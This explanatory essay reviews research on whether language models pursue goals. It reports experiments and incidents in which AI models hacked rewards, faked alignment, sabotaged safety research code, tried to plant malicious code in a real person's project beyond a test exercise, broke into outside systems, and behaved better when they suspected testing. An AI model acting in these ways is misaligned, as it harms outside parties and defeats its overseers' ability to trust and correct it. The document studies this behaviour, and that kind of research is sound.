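Suppose a language model controls the cleaning robot and plays a conscientious cleaner. We can predict that it will take a crisp packet to the bin, but we can't tell why from the persona alone. It might want the litter in the bin, it might want to please whoever is watching, or it might do so because cleaners in its training text usually take crisp packets to bins.

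Human text records habits as well as plans, so a network could learn what a character wants and work out what that character would do. Or it could learn what such characters typically do in the situations people write about, which would be a very large set of dispositions. The two mechanisms would produce different behaviour in a situation nobody has described. Knowing that training selects a persona therefore helps us narrow down how a model will behave, but we can't tell from this which kind of mechanism produces the behaviour.

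The Assistant may also not be the only part of the system that could have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a role. At the other, the network runs the character like an operating system and has no goals of its own. In between, training might add a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user seemed to lose interest. The system would then promote engagement even though none of its personas had that goal, and the switching mechanism could be a disposition that doesn't represent any outcome.

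One of their experiments tested for preferences outside the Assistant's words. The researchers wrote a message from a user who promises to flip a coin and then ask for a probability calculation if it lands heads, or for help with something very harmful if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held on average over 50 variants with other tasks and with heads and tails swapped, while the pretrained version of the model typically gave each result about 50%.

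The model may have been steering the conversation towards a task the Assistant prefers. But safety training could also have made any text that leads to a harmful request less probable, in which case the model would favour "heads" without representing a preferred outcome. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

### A map, a plan and a useless key

A model's actions can look aimless even when it is pursuing a goal, because it represents its surroundings poorly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish this from the lack of a goal by comparing a model's moves with what its activations contain. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked for one move at a time. The grids ranged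 from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. So unlike the CoinRun agents, the model had no strong tendency to go in one direction, and it could head for a goal wherever the text placed it.

Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. On an open floor, about half of all random moves would do that. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Langosco's agents had earned rewards for using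 their keys, but Arghal and colleagues suggest that this model associates keys with progress in games. If so, pretraining can supply both a goal and dispositions that interfere with it.

Next, the researchers trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They placed the agent and the goal only roughly, and often missed walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map.

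About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The mistakes are more informative. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. We would expect this if the model was heading for the goal with an inaccurate idea of where things were. Some of this agreement must be luck, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, and any inaccurate map would make some mistakes look correct.

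The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. A probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations just before the model's written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from those just after it. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activations before the reasoning, and less often from those after it. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing.

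The causal evidence is the weakest. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones recorded when the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the description is much like showing the model a different grid. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, researchers could edit one step of a plan and the network would rearrange the rest.

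### Pleasing a flawed judge

If a goal combines with new knowledge, it should produce behaviour that training never rewarded. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 flaws in reward models, the networks that developers train to predict human ratings and then use to score another model's answers. One invented flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on made-up documents about these flaws, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

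The model also exploited the other five reward-model biases, which it had only read about. This would be expected if it had learned a single goal of getting high scores from reward models, because it could combine that goal with what it had read. It would be surprising if the model had learned only 47 separate responses, since a habit of putting chocolate in recipes doesn't affect answers to unrelated questions. The result is among the better evidence that training can give a language model something more general than the responses it rewards.

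Training on 47 flaws may instead have led the model to portray the Assistant as the kind of AI that the documents describe, with all 52 habits. The Pangolin experiment shows that training on descriptions of an AI's behaviour can be enough to change how a model acts. A devaluation test could help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers could add documents reporting that reward models no longer favour chocolate, but that AI systems still put it in everything. The model should stop adding chocolate if it is pursuing high scores, and keep adding it if it is imitating the AI systems in the documents.

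The researchers also built this objective deliberately, so the experiment shows what training can produce rather than what it usually produces. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained identified the objective.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model they had trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. They had not intended this broad change, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

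OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the same effect after training on wrong answers in many other subjects. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give bad advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. The model's first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Reinforcement learning could also cause the effect. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for false information or vulnerable code, the model became misaligned more generally. In its written reasoning, it occasionally described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

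To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features. They trained it on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, before that model had seen the bad advice. One feature became much more active after GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers than after it was trained on right ones. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain.

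Adding this feature's pattern to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, although strong additions sometimes made the answers incoherent. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, almost eliminating it in the model trained on insecure code but working less well in one trained on bad legal advice. Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code also reduced its measured misalignment to zero.

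These edits are good evidence that narrow training strengthened something general that pretraining had already supplied. If training had installed a separate disposition for each subject, the behaviour wouldn't have spread from car maintenance to bank robbery. But the feature looks more like a trait than a goal representation, because there is no single outcome that it helps to bring about. A spiteful person, similarly, may insult one colleague and mislead another without any further aim. OpenAI also mostly measured models' answers to open-ended questions, not whether the models pursued anything over many steps.

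In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit before it can report a failure. They then applied reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed such cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on every test of misalignment. When the researchers simply asked about its goals, half of its responses involved reasoning about how to appear aligned. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

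Training had never rewarded sabotage, but the project was meant to help detect cheating, so sabotaging it could serve a goal of cheating without being caught. The persona account explains the sabotage differently. A programmer who cheats on every test is probably dishonest in other ways, and in fiction, a dishonest AI sabotages the people trying to catch it.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated almost every time, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Marks and colleagues compare this method, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. In the Bayesian example, it corresponds to the case where the user asks for insecure code, so supplying the code reveals nothing about character.

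The difference in later conduct could be explained without supposing that training acts on motives, because the network's input differed even though the rewarded actions were the same. Training might have produced a disposition to cheat when the instructions permit it, which would have little effect elsewhere because most instructions contain no such permission. Testing the inoculated model on similar programming tasks without the permission would help to choose between these explanations. If it still cheats there but doesn't sabotage anything, the disposition can't depend on the permission, and the account in terms of character looks better.

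The same experiments also produced a clear example of behaviour that depends on context. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model ordinary safety training based on conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on longer tasks in which it took actions. It could have been planning around a single bad motive in every situation and hiding that motive in conversations, or the good behaviour it learned in conversations could simply have failed to carry over to the longer tasks.

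### What a model answers and what it does

A serious incident in 2026 let researchers study this gap in much more detail. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project, after describing that person as a simulated part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

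*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing.

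With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

This resembles a devaluation test. If the model's actions had depended on a goal of not harming people, learning that the target was a real person should have stopped it at once. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, its good answers come from a disposition, or perhaps a goal, that is active mainly when the model is questioned directly.

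However, when the researchers also added a section that explicitly ruled out attacking, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. This change required no retraining, so the attack wasn't a fixed habit that ran regardless of new information. Either a goal of finishing the task within its stated rules or a simple disposition to obey prohibitions would explain why a ban worked where facts about harm did not.

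A third explanation is that the model's reasoning was biased. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on this point, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers have such files. In 26%, it argued that other ways into the network were blocked, so this one must be intended. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability can't explain them.

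Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If they are right, a represented outcome influenced the model's conclusions as well as its actions. But training could also have reinforced a habit of writing excuses, if runs containing them tended to continue and succeed. Mistaken beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, since the model continued to attack in situations where it gave the right answer when asked.

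Other models showed the gap too. Six of the seven compared in the replays frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depended on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. Models that did stop typically did not undo what had already been done to the maintainer. A model with the goal of protecting that person would have a reason to undo it, whereas a disposition to refuse harmful steps would only lead a model to stop.

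The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it didn't. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
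|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. If the obstacles disappeared, we might expect GPT-5.5 to attack and Opus 5.5 not to. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects what determines the models' actions, which the researchers had no independent way to check.

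The low figures for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models recognised the exercise as an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. They may have better motives, or they may behave well when they suspect a test.

### Signs of reward-seeking

The recent incidents suggest that some frontier models pursue success at a task with too little regard for anything else. Anthropic investigated several similar incidents involving its own models and found two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were reckless, willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusions help to complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence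 is indirect, because they lack details of the training.

In another incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. That motive is closer to wanting reward than a desire to complete the task would be.

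A reward-seeker would want to know how a task is scored, but so would an agent that wanted to do the task properly and was unsure what counted as success. A kludge might also contain a general habit of looking for the scoring rules, because knowing them helps with almost any task that has a score. An interest in scoring therefore isn't enough to refute Turner's prediction that reward-seeking wouldn't arise spontaneously.

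Developers could help separate these motives by truthfully telling a model, halfway through a task, that nobody will score or train on the rest of the run. A model whose goal is reward then has no reason to continue, while one whose goal is a working program still does. A disposition to finish tasks would also keep the model going, so developers might need to block its usual method of finishing as well and see whether it looks for another.

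Such a test works only if the model accepts what the developers tell it. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. If a model doubts that the score is gone, it may keep working for reward, much as people in the snack experiments may have kept responding for food they still wanted.
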